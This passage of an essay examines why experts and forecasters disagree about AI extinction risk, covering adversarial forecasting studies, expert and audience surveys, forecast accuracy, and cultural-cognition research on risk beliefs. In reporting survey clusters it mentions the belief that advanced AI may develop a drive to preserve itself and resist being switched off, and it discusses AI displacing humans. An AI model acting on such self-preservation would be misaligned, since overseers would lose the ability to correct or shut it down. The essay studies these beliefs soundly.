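The researchers also found that the groups' longer-term expectations agreed a good deal. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But when asked what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

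The two groups' estimates of harm over the next thousand years were much closer than their p(doom)s. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of at least one of several bad outcomes from AI, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the human population and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

Since this question covered a longer period and milder outcomes than the one about catastrophe by 2100, it is hard to tell how much each difference contributed to the agreement. On a question about the death of more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the medians were 32% and 1%, so broadening the event a little while keeping the deadline left a large gap. Spreading the sceptics' 30% evenly over a thousand years would put only about 2.3 percentage points of it before 2100. A large part of the dispute therefore seems to be about when AI will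 become dangerous.

"Sceptic" is a misleading name for some of the people with low estimates. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response, because both were far too high. A list of p(doom)s would place that person among those who aren't very worried.

### Information, worldview or identity

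The last hypothesis was that the groups' disagreements about the world went beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes the sudden end of humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from the history of species, in which more intelligent animals have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

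Commenters under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about that last difference. One said nobody could call it a worldview without checking whether the concerned group also trusts long arguments on other subjects, because trusting them only on AI may be special pleading. Another thought the difference might come from the positions themselves, because a person who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a person who expects no break can point to the past. Someone replied that this was true, but that long arguments about the future are usually wrong even when there is a good excuse for making them.

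The same commenter saw more reason for bias among AI safety researchers than among superforecasters, because the researchers would be some of the most important people in history if they were right. But superforecasters also have a self-image to protect. Their reputations come from short-term questions on which dramatic predictions usually fail, and it might be painful to decide that their habit of doubting such predictions had misled them about something as important as AI catastrophe.

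Missing information seems a poor explanation for most of the gap in this study, since the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their estimates. The study is much less helpful for determining whether worldview or identity explains the gap. A person who distrusts long arguments and a person who wants to stay in good standing with other superforecasters would both hear the case for danger, summarise it accurately and keep their estimate. The researchers did not measure how strongly participants identified with their group and could not assign them to groups at random.

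There are only hints of group feeling. Asked for the best arguments for low risk, one sceptic wrote that the concerned team "spends too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity", which is a criticism of people rather than an argument about what AI will do. A better test would measure identification before the discussion and hide the authorship of arguments from half the participants. If identity affects how people judge arguments, those who identify most strongly with their side should be more receptive to the other side's arguments when authorship is hidden. Laboratory experiments on motivated reasoning have used similar designs, though on other subjects.

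The groups may also have differed in personality. The sceptics spent more time on each question, were more likely to meet deadlines and answered more email, so the institute wondered whether they were more conscientious. Early readers of the study suspected that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Both ideas are guesses and would be hard to test with 22 people.

### Whether familiarity makes people worried

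The sceptics in that project had already heard many of the arguments and remained unconvinced. Most AI experts have studied those arguments much less closely. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how well they knew several ideas from AI safety and ordinary machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements about the risks.

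The answers formed the two clusters described earlier. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could simply switch off an AI that behaved badly, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Safety researchers rated the claim that people can always turn AI off at 1.3 on average, where 5 means strong agreement, and academics rated it at 2.9.

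The least worried experts also knew the least about safety concepts. The most worried experts were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning. Across the whole sample, 33% had never heard of the alignment problem or had heard only the name, and 63% said the same of instrumental convergence. Field's summary, quoted earlier, says 21% had heard of instrumental convergence at all, but if 63% knew at most the name, at least 37% had heard of it, so one of the figures must be wrong or use a different definition.

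Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. Those who replied may be unusually interested in AI safety or unusually irritated by it. About 9% of the respondents, or roughly ten people, were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. People who have just spent a fellowship on AI safety will know its vocabulary and will probably be worried too, so including them could produce part of the link between familiarity and concern.

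The link is also only a correlation. Learning about instrumental convergence might make an engineer worried, but an engineer who is already worried is more likely to read about AI safety and come across the term. Friends in the AI safety community could both make an engineer worried and teach them the vocabulary. Familiarity with some of the concepts is a better measure of contact with that community than of understanding. Yudkowsky coined the phrase "coherent extrapolated volition", which 77% of the experts barely knew or had never heard of, and someone can think hard about whether AI will resist control without ever coming across it.

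To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the arguments to a random half of a group of experts and measure everyone's estimates some months later. The median sceptic's 80 hours suggest that learning more does not always raise estimates by much. But the study's researchers chose sceptics whose estimates were still below 1% after a four-month tournament, so these sceptics were probably unusually hard to persuade.

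### An evening at Harvard

Newcomers may be easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on his and Yudkowsky's book. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for the next 35 minutes, raising counterarguments and also prompting him to explain his case. The audience then asked questions.

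About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, and the mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down |
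|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

One more person knew nothing at all about the subject beforehand.

This pattern is roughly what one would expect if the audience were learning from the talk, because people who have already heard an argument should move less when they hear it again. Estimates before the event were similar at every level of familiarity, so newcomers did not have more room to rise. The apparent fall among experts is very weak evidence because it comes from only two people, both self-described experts.

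Social pressure could produce a similar pattern. After an hour with a confident speaker and a sympathetic crowd, people with no settled view might be the most likely to go along with them. The survey's anonymity would have reduced that pressure but not removed it. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, so learning nothing new there might have made someone feel more like an expert.

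The study had no control group, such as an audience that heard a sceptic or a talk on another subject, so it is unclear how much of the change came from Soares's arguments. There was also no later survey to check whether the change lasted. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate was high before it began. Soares and his interviewer wrote the paper. They acknowledge most of these weaknesses, but Soares clearly had an interest in finding that his talk worked.

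Field found that experts who knew more were more worried, but in the Harvard audience familiarity and worry were unrelated before the talk and slightly negatively related after it. Both results could be right. If people who know little come to such a talk mainly when they are already worried, the audience would not show a link between knowledge and worry even if one exists among people in general.

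### How the forecasts have fared

Events since 2022 have begun to show which side understood AI progress better. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress.

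| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters by more. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, multiplying these ratios would give about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four largely measured whether AI progressed quickly, so the evidence is probably much weaker than that.

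The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as bioweapons and renewable energy. Neither group beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. Participants' accuracy on these questions did not correlate with their beliefs about existential risk.

More recent results on AI progress point the same way. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for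 when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Todd had been more optimistic about progress than most people, but gave this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Forecasts that AI would have little effect on jobs and economic growth by now, including Todd's, have held up. Many of the sceptics would have expected roughly this slow economic response to fast technical progress.

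Some worried forecasters instead overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI advancing from automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, assessed it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Their error was smaller than that of most forecasters, who had underestimated the pace.

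It is much harder to tell whether these surprises changed anyone's p(doom). Nobody seems to have asked the tournament's participants, or the 22, for their estimates again. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* quoted an expert panel's estimates that the chance of an AI-related catastrophe was 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. These low estimates come from different people answering a different question, so they cannot show a rise or a fall since 2022.

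The 22 participants predicted how their risk estimates would change if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, which was one possible crux of their disagreement. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%. The sceptics expected to put the risk at 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't, while the concerned group expected to put it at 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't. So if the mathematical results of 2026 meet the question's conditions, something most participants thought unlikely has happened, and by their own predictions it should hardly have changed their estimates.

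Faster progress should matter more through its effect on timing. Many sceptics thought AI could do great harm eventually but probably not this century. If recent progress persuades a sceptic that AI will overtake people in 2100 rather than 2450, they should shift some of the risk they had placed in later centuries to earlier dates and raise their estimate for 2100. A sceptic could still reply that mathematical skill is weak evidence about whether AI would want to kill people or be able to.

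One of the concerned group's main cruxes was whether five alignment researchers would change their opinions. One of the five, Paul Christiano, has since become more worried about losing control of AI in the near term, Chivers reported. Three of the other four could still halve their estimates by 2030. Many of the tournament's other questions, including some about AI progress, will also resolve that year.

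### Structured disagreement as a remedy

Adversarial collaborations on any subject seldom end with one side giving in. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked scholars who had taken part in them whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Several in the last group said they had learned when each side's theory holds. The AI project's failure to bring the estimates together is therefore not very unusual. The project also clarified the dispute in a similar way, by showing that much of it was about timing.

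Liv Boeree has organised a cheaper format, which she calls an "anti-debate", between Daniel Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball. After arguing about AI regulation in the usual way, each had to make the best case for the other's view, criticise their own and look for common ground. Boeree describes the format as experimental and asked viewers what they thought of it. Surveying viewers before and after, along with a comparison group that watched an ordinary debate, would show whether the format changes minds or only makes the discussion more polite.

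Delphi studies can include far more people. Experts answer the same questions over several rounds, usually seeing a summary of the group's answers before they revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a three-round study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. But people who see the majority's view may move towards it without hearing a new argument. Asking everyone to answer before seeing the group's answers, and to give a reason for any later change, would help researchers tell persuasion from deference.

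The Forecasting Research Institute has suggested that future collaborations might work better with fewer people, more time and meetings in person. Participants might also get further by working out which safeguards they all want than by spending another 80 hours on their estimates. The sceptic who thought a 1% risk and a 25% risk called for the same response was closer to the concerned group on policy than on probability.

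## Group identity and beliefs about nuclear power, climate change and genetic engineering

The project with 22 participants was too small to show whether worldview or group loyalty kept their estimates apart. Since the early 1980s, social scientists have asked many thousands of people about nuclear power, pollution, climate change and other disputed dangers, and about how they think society should work. The two sets of answers tend to correlate, but researchers still disagree about how strongly and why.

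### Choosing which dangers to fear

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky started much of this research with their book *Risk and Culture* (1982). They reasoned that people face more dangers than they can attend to and so must have some way of choosing among them. Douglas had lived among the Lele in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Lele suffered from fevers, tuberculosis, leprosy and many other diseases, but worried mainly about lightning, barrenness and bronchitis. Douglas and Wildavsky argued that Americans who feared nuclear power and air pollution were also choosing among dangers, and that their choice depended on the kind of society they wanted.

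Their account, known as the cultural theory of risk, sorts ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is how much people depend on one another and act together. "Grid" is how much rank, sex, age or office determines what each person may do. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Kahan divides the theory into two claims. The first is that particular fears help sustain particular ways of life, because a danger gives people a reason to condemn whoever causes it. The second is that people come to hold the fears that support the way of life they already prefer.

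The theory's main example was environmental risk. It predicts that individualists will doubt that factories are dangerous, because the danger would justify restrictions on business. People who favour hierarchy will doubt it too, because such warnings imply that the people in charge are incompetent. Egalitarians already blame industry for inequality, so they will find it easy to believe that industry is also poisoning the air.

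Douglas and Wildavsky applied the same reasoning to campaign groups. The New York Review of Books summarised their argument as being that a group needs a cause that helps keep its members together. *The role of worldviews in the governance of sustainable mobility* describes how they compared the Sierra Club with two more egalitarian groups, Friends of the Earth and the antinuclear Clamshell Alliance. The Sierra Club, which was fairly hierarchical, was prepared to trade some conservation for economic benefits, while the other two tended to emphasise possible disasters.

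Many environmentalists disliked the theory. John Adams recalls in his 2024 essay, also called *Risk and Culture*, that the most committed saw it as part of a conspiracy by the chemical and nuclear industries. Their suspicion is understandable, because someone could use the theory to dismiss any warning as a product of the speaker's politics, which would be an example of the genetic fallacy.

### Kahan's two scales

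To test the theory, Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, made the first attempt to measure worldviews around 1990, with separate scales for hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism. A person could score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, and the theory made no clear prediction about such people. The egalitarianism scale also included a question about whether the misuse of scientific knowledge was a serious problem, which is close to asking about technological risk itself.

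Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues replaced these with two scales that each run between opposites. One runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the other from individualism to communitarianism, so everybody has a single position on each. People say how strongly they agree with statements such as these:

| Agreement counts towards | Statement |
|---|---|
| Hierarchy | "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." |
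| Egalitarianism | "Discrimination against minorities is still a very serious problem in our society." |
| Individualism | "Government regulations are almost always a waste of everyone's time and money." |
| Communitarianism | "It's society's responsibility to make sure everyone's basic needs are met." |

None of these statements mentions the climate or a reactor, although the one about regulation comes fairly close to the subject.

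Kahan's example of a hierarchical individualist is the cowboy in the old Marlboro advertisements, who resents outsiders interfering with his ranch but expects his wife, children and ranch hands to keep to their roles. He will probably dismiss the danger of methane from his cows but worry about the decline of the traditional family. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2012), reports that men with this outlook also tend to think high business taxes will harm society. They seem fearless only when researchers don't ask about risks like these.

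The statements are very American, as Douglas herself complained, and Kahan suspects that they would work badly in translation. He argues that measuring the same outlook in different countries requires different questions. The same outlook may also produce different fears from one country to another. Zeng, Jiang and Yuan (2020), in *Environmental Risk Perception, Risk Culture, and Pro-Environmental Behavior*, found that young people in China were more likely to protect the environment if they scored higher on hierarchy or on egalitarianism. In the United States, hierarchy usually goes with less concern about the environment.

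### The white male effect

*Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) reports a telephone survey in which 1,512 Americans rated the health risks of 25 things, including nuclear power, cigarettes and suntanning. White men gave all 25 significantly lower ratings than white women did, while nonwhite men and women differed significantly only on stress. This "white male effect" is the best-known survey finding in the field. It is hard to explain by a general tendency for women to be more cautious, since that should produce a similar gap among nonwhite people.

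To find out which white men accounted for the difference, the researchers removed the least worried ones until the average for the rest matched everybody else's. They had to remove 246 of 616, or 40%, although later papers, including *Gender, race, and perceived risk*, usually give the figure as 30%. The 246 were richer, better educated and more conservative than other respondents. Of these men, 63% trusted the experts and engineers who build, run and regulate nuclear plants, compared with 40% of everyone else, and 43% thought that equal rights had gone too far, compared with 31%.

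However, removing the lowest scores always raises a group's average, so this procedure would seem to explain the low average of any group. Another 124 people, most of them white women, had scores in the same low range. The survey therefore shows that unworried people were disproportionately white men with certain attitudes, but not that white men fall into two distinct groups.

Melissa Finucane and colleagues found the effect again in a survey of 1,204 adults that included more nonwhite people. They suggested that white men see less risk partly because they feel more in control. Science News' *Risky Business* reported an objection from the psychologist Margo Wilson, who thought the team had dismissed biology too quickly. She argued that risk-taking may have helped young men find mates, but that questions about nuclear power can't test this idea because the technology is too recent for any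 evolved tendency to concern it. Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004) examined another explanation, that women and nonwhite people feel more vulnerable and more unjustly treated. Those feelings mattered, but after the researchers controlled for them, race and sex still predicted people's answers.

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2005), in *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, tested whether worldviews could account for the effect. They surveyed 1,844 adults and combined each person's ratings of nuclear power, global warming and pollution into one score. They split each worldview scale at its midpoint to form four groups. The table shows each group's average score, with higher numbers meaning more concern.

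| | Hierarchical individualist | Hierarchical communitarian | Egalitarian individualist | Egalitarian communitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 2.61 | 2.80 | 3.10 | 3.23 |
| White women | 2.90 | 3.07 | 3.28 | 3.35 |
| Black men | 3.21 | 3.33 | 3.25 | 3.38 |
| Black women | 3.31 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.34 |

White men with opposite outlooks differed by 0.62, or one standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores vary). That is twice the average gap between white men and white women. Among egalitarian communitarians, race and sex made no significant difference. The figures for Black hierarchical individualists are much less certain because the sample included only about a dozen such men.

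White men were also far more likely than Black men to be hierarchical individualists, the least worried group (49% compared with 8%). If white men had held the four outlooks in the same proportions as Black men, their average would have risen from 2.83 to about 3.09, closing roughly half the gap. The other half remains because white men scored lower than Black men with the same outlook.

Kahan and colleagues explain the pattern by status: a man whose standing depends on running a business or holding authority has something to lose if people decide industry is dangerous. By the same reasoning, they expected women with hierarchical views to worry most about the health risks of abortion, which these women might see as an insult to motherhood, and the survey bore this out. The published version, *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007), attributes such patterns to identity-protective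 cognition, the hypothesis that people assess evidence in ways that keep them in good standing with their group. The survey is consistent with this hypothesis, but also with people simply trusting information from others like themselves.

### Climate beliefs and scientific knowledge

In a 2012 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Kahan and colleagues tested whether people disagree about climate change mainly because some of them understand too little science. If so, people who know more science should agree with each other more. They surveyed 1,540 American adults, measured their knowledge of basic scientific facts and their ability to reason with numbers, and asked them to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10.

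People who scored better were very slightly less worried. The correlations were about −0.05 for scientific knowledge and −0.09 for numeracy, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Worldview mattered far more. Hierarchical individualists gave an average rating of about 3, and egalitarian communitarians about 7. The gap was largest among people with the best scores. Hierarchical individualists who knew more science were less worried than others who shared their worldview, while knowledgeable egalitarian communitarians were, if anything, a little more worried. The gap over nuclear power also widened with knowledge.

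Kahan interprets this to mean that people who reason well are better at defending what their group believes. But they may also follow the news more closely and so know better what their group thinks. The survey cannot separate these explanations because it measured knowledge and belief at the same time, so researchers have tried to separate them with experiments.

The result shows that an average can hide opposite effects in different groups. If learning more science raised concern by two points in half the public and lowered it by two points in the other half, knowledge and concern would look unrelated across the whole public. The surveys of AI experts and of the Harvard audience compared familiarity with worry but did not divide people by worldview, so they could have missed a pattern like this.

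Ana-Maria Bliuc's earlier studies helped to show that identifying with an opinion-based group predicts political action. In 2015, she and her colleagues applied this idea to climate change, surveying several hundred Americans who either accepted or rejected the view that humans are changing the climate. They asked how strongly people identified with others who shared their belief, whether they thought their side could succeed, and how angry they were with the other side. The answers predicted how willing both believers and sceptics were to act for their cause.

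Bliuc and colleagues' evidence goes further than Kahan's because they measured group identification directly. They concluded that more education about climate science was unlikely to end the conflict, and that making either side angrier could worsen it. Their survey supports the link between identity and action, but they did not test any way of reducing the conflict. Like the Polish studies of attitudes to AI, the survey also cannot show whether the identity or the belief came first.

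### Scientists and nuclear waste

Experts' views of risk also vary with their field. In 1993 the political scientists Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith published a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear waste and other environmental risks. Life scientists saw more danger in nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented.

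Scientists at universities or in state and local government also saw greater nuclear risks than those who worked for federal organisations, private laboratories or business consultancies, even within the same field. Their judgements also correlated with their political ideology. According to *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023), experts tend to be particularly tolerant of risks from technology close to their own discipline. Flynn and colleagues cite a survey in which women saw more nuclear risk than men even among physical scientists.

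Some of these differences may reflect real expertise. A biologist knows more about what radiation does to cells, and an engineer knows more about how long a steel container will last, so each may give most weight to the part of the problem they understand. The differences between employers are harder to justify by expertise. People with certain views could be more likely to end up at certain employers, or the employers could influence their views.

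The anthropologist Steve Rayner made a stronger claim about influence, arguing that worldviews belong to institutions and that people adopt a new one whenever they move to a new setting. Kahan replied that this would be easy to test in principle, by moving people at random between nuclear plants, universities and trading floors and seeing whether their beliefs about risk changed. Polling the people already in each place would not rule out selection. Kahan doubted that the experiment would support Rayner but knew of nobody who had tried it. The same experiment in AI companies and safety organisations would largely show how far colleagues influence p(doom).

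### Why some technologies divide people and others don't

When the Pew Research Center surveyed Americans in 2016, 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats thought genetically modified (GM) food was worse for health than other food. The parties were this close even though GM food could have been divisive, since large companies sell it, activists call it unnatural, and it raises questions about regulation. They were much further apart on climate change. In another Pew survey that year, 15% of conservative Republicans and 79% of liberal Democrats said that human activity was the main cause of global warming, and the gap between moderates in the two parties was almost 30 percentage points.

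People who doubt GM food tend to know less about science and trust it less. Doubts about vaccines tend to go with religious belief, and doubts about climate change with conservative politics, a link that is strongest in North America. So people who reject a scientific consensus on one subject do not necessarily reject it on another.

Cues from party leaders are one likely reason for the contrast between climate change and GM food. In the late 1990s, about half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats and two-fifths of Republicans said so. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the debate of autumn 1997, when President Clinton campaigned for an international climate agreement and many Republicans in Congress opposed it. They found that the two parties' supporters had already started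 to move apart, in the directions their leaders favoured.

Opinion on GM food never split as clearly into sides. Congress passed a national labelling law in 2016 with votes from both parties, and a Democratic president signed it. Many Americans had also given the subject little thought. In a 2013 Rutgers University survey, more than half said they knew very little or nothing about GM food.

Organised campaigns probably contributed to the division over climate change. Peter Jacques, Riley Dunlap and Mark Freeman examined 141 books that expressed scepticism about environmental problems and linked more than 90% of them to conservative think tanks. But Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula analysed decades of news coverage and found that it contained fewer messages from organised sceptics than from Democratic politicians. Republican scepticism tended to rise after Democrats spoke out more. Some Republicans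 may have reacted against Democrats more than they followed their own party. If so, a politician who adopts a true warning can make it less credible to the other party's supporters.

Campaigning alone doesn't split the public along political lines. When American GM soybeans began arriving in Europe in 1996, soon after the scandal over mad cow disease, Greenpeace and other groups campaigned hard against them. Opposition spread widely, and supermarkets took GM products off their shelves. No prominent European party campaigned in favor of GM products, which may be why so many people came to oppose them.

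Timing may matter too, as Kahan has argued by comparing two vaccines against sexually transmitted viruses. The hepatitis B vaccine became a routine childhood injection in the United States in the 1990s, and most parents heard about it from a doctor. In 2006 the drug company Merck launched a vaccine against human papillomavirus, at first only for girls and women, and lobbied states to require it for schoolgirls. Many parents therefore first heard of it through a political argument about sex, parental rights and corporate influence. Kahan thinks a quieter introduction, for both sexes, could have avoided much of the conflict. That seems plausible, but most children also received the two vaccines at different ages, and comparing two cases cannot show which difference mattered.

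### How much worldviews explain

Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, argued in the late 1990s that researchers had exaggerated the importance of worldviews. In his studies, worldviews explained only about 5% to 10% of the variation in how people rated risks. A person's attitude to the technology, or a belief that it tampers with nature, predicted their ratings much better.

Kahan and colleagues' figures are fairly close to Sjöberg's. Race, sex, age, income, education, party and similar characteristics together explained 21% of the variation in environmental concern. Adding the two worldview scales raised this to 27%. The researchers correctly describe this gain of six percentage points as an increase of nearly 30% in explanatory power, relative to the original 21%. The characteristics and scales together left 73% of the variation unexplained.

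Defenders of the scales reply that everything else predicts risk beliefs even less well. In the same survey, hierarchy was more strongly related to concern than party was, and income was barely related to it. The Cultural Cognition Project says the two scales also explain more of the variation in climate beliefs than party or ideology. *Public perceptions of climate tipping points* makes a similar claim for a wide range of risks, and adds that worldviews predict risk beliefs better than education, income or personality.

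Imprecise questions also hide part of any relationship. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second)

In the survey, the reliabilities were 0.81 for the hierarchy scale and 0.72 for environmental concern. Correcting for measurement error would raise an observed correlation of 0.30 to 0.30 ÷ √(0.81 × 0.72) ≈ 0.39. The share of variation explained would rise from 9% to about 15%, leaving most of it unexplained.

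A weak relationship among individuals can produce a large difference between groups. Suppose egalitarianism and concern have a correlation of 0.30 and both follow a bell curve. About 60% of the more egalitarian half of the public would then be more worried than the typical person, compared with about 40% of the other half. The share would be about 71% in the most egalitarian tenth and about 29% in the most hierarchical tenth. If campaigners come mainly from the ends of the scale, public debate will look far more divided than public opinion is.

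Sjöberg's objection is therefore strong against anyone who claims to know why a particular person fears nuclear power, but weaker against the claim that worldviews help determine which side people take. Sjöberg's own alternative also has a problem, because a general dislike of nuclear power is so close to believing it is dangerous that one hardly explains the other.

### The scales applied to AI

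In spring 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used versions of Kahan's scales to study attitudes to AI. They surveyed 3,524 American adults and, separately, 425 students on an online master's course, most of whom worked in technology. They measured individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and scepticism about technology, then asked about AI in general and about uses such as medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and weapons.

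Individualists were more supportive of using AI, as they usually are of other technologies. Egalitarians were also more supportive, although they are usually less so. The researchers suggest that people may have expected automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. Conservatives were more hesitant than liberals about using AI, but also less supportive of government regulation of it. On climate change, by contrast, people who doubt the danger also tend to oppose regulation.

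Adding the four values increased the explained variation in whether people expected AI to benefit society, from 11% to 26%. This looks much stronger than the result for environmental risk, but part of the increase comes from asking nearly the same thing twice. One of the statements used to measure scepticism about technology was that it "has become dangerous and unmanageable", and someone who agrees with that will naturally expect less benefit from AI.

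The political pattern varies across other studies. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* found that more conservative people were more averse to such AI. In Britain, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, found that people's positions on left–right and libertarian–authoritarian scales shape the benefits and drawbacks they see in AI. Većkalov and colleagues (2023), in *Who Is Skeptical About Scientific Innovation?*, surveyed 614 people in the Netherlands and found that the most consistent predictor of scepticism about AI, nanotechnology and human gene editing was spirituality, a reliance on personal experience over religious or scientific authority. One member of that team told CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, that political ideology is usually not a primary cause of scepticism about AI.

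The largest study also suggests that opinions about AI have not settled into camps. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, sorted 40,960 World Values Survey respondents from 24 countries into 11 groups by their values and social position, without using their opinions of AI. The share who thought AI was good for humanity ranged only from 49% to 62% across the groups. Most of the disagreement was within groups, and optimism about science and technology predicted opinions of AI better than anything else. More secular people were more favourable to AI in one group but seemed less favourable in another.

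A difference of 13 percentage points is much smaller than the 64-point gap between liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans on climate change, although the questions and groups are too different for a close comparison. Flanders and Nungsari cite research suggesting that opinions become more consistent when parties compete over an issue or prominent people keep giving cues about it. On that view, AI in these surveys looks more like GM food than climate change.

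None of these surveys measured p(doom), and no published study seems to have tested Kahan's scales against it. The results may not carry over, because someone can expect AI to be good for jobs and medicine and still see a 10% chance that it will kill everyone. Cultural theory would predict that individualists give low estimates, because a high one could justify a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. Its prediction for egalitarians is less clear, since they might welcome a warning about a danger created by powerful companies, or distrust it because some of those companies' executives are giving it.

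## Experiments on reasoning to protect one's group, and the objections to them

Identity-protective cognition is the hypothesis that people assess evidence in ways that keep them in good standing with their group. It implies that the same person would judge the same evidence differently if her group had no stake in the answer. The surveys of worldviews described earlier cannot establish this causal claim.

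A good test of whether people reason to protect their group randomly assigns them to versions that present the same evidence but change what an answer means to the group. It also has to rule out the effects of anything else that changes with that meaning, especially whether the evidence fits what people already believe. Most of the dispute about these experiments is over this last requirement.

### Why one person might gain from it

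In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues argue that it can be rational for an individual to reason this way. An ordinary citizen who is wrong about climate change suffers almost no harm from the mistake, because her vote and purchases are too insignificant to affect the climate. If she disagrees with her friends about it, she may lose their trust and perhaps some income.

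Suppose that a business owner has a 1 in 100 million chance of bringing about a policy worth £10,000 to her if she changes her mind. The expected benefit is a hundredth of a penny. If changing her mind also has a 5% chance of losing her a customer worth £2,000, the expected cost is £100, a million times as much. Kahan and his colleagues think people avoid such losses through habits of reasoning they develop unconsciously, not by doing this sum. If everyone reasons this way, a country can fail to agree on facts that all its citizens need to know.

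They also think the conditions for it are rare. Americans do not divide into camps over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example, so nobody risks a friendship by accepting the evidence.

The argument shows that people have an incentive, but not that they act on it. It also includes only the citizen's own gain. If the policy were worth £10,000 to each of 300 million people, the same tiny chance of bringing it about would be worth £30,000 to the country. Someone who cared about strangers would then have a good reason to get the facts right.

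### Balanced information about nanotechnology

In the 2000s few Americans knew much about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Those who said they did were much more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks, so many commentators expected the public to like it more as people learned about it. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2009) tested that expectation with 1,862 people, some of whom read a balanced account of the risks and benefits while others read nothing.

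In a brief for the Pew Charitable Trusts (2009), the researchers explain that the account moved people in opposite directions rather than making them more favourable in general. Compared with similar people who had read nothing, those with individualist and hierarchical values became more likely to think nanotechnology's benefits outweighed its risks, and those with egalitarian and communitarian values became more likely to think the reverse. People who already knew about nanotechnology tended to be individualist and hierarchical, which may be why they liked it.

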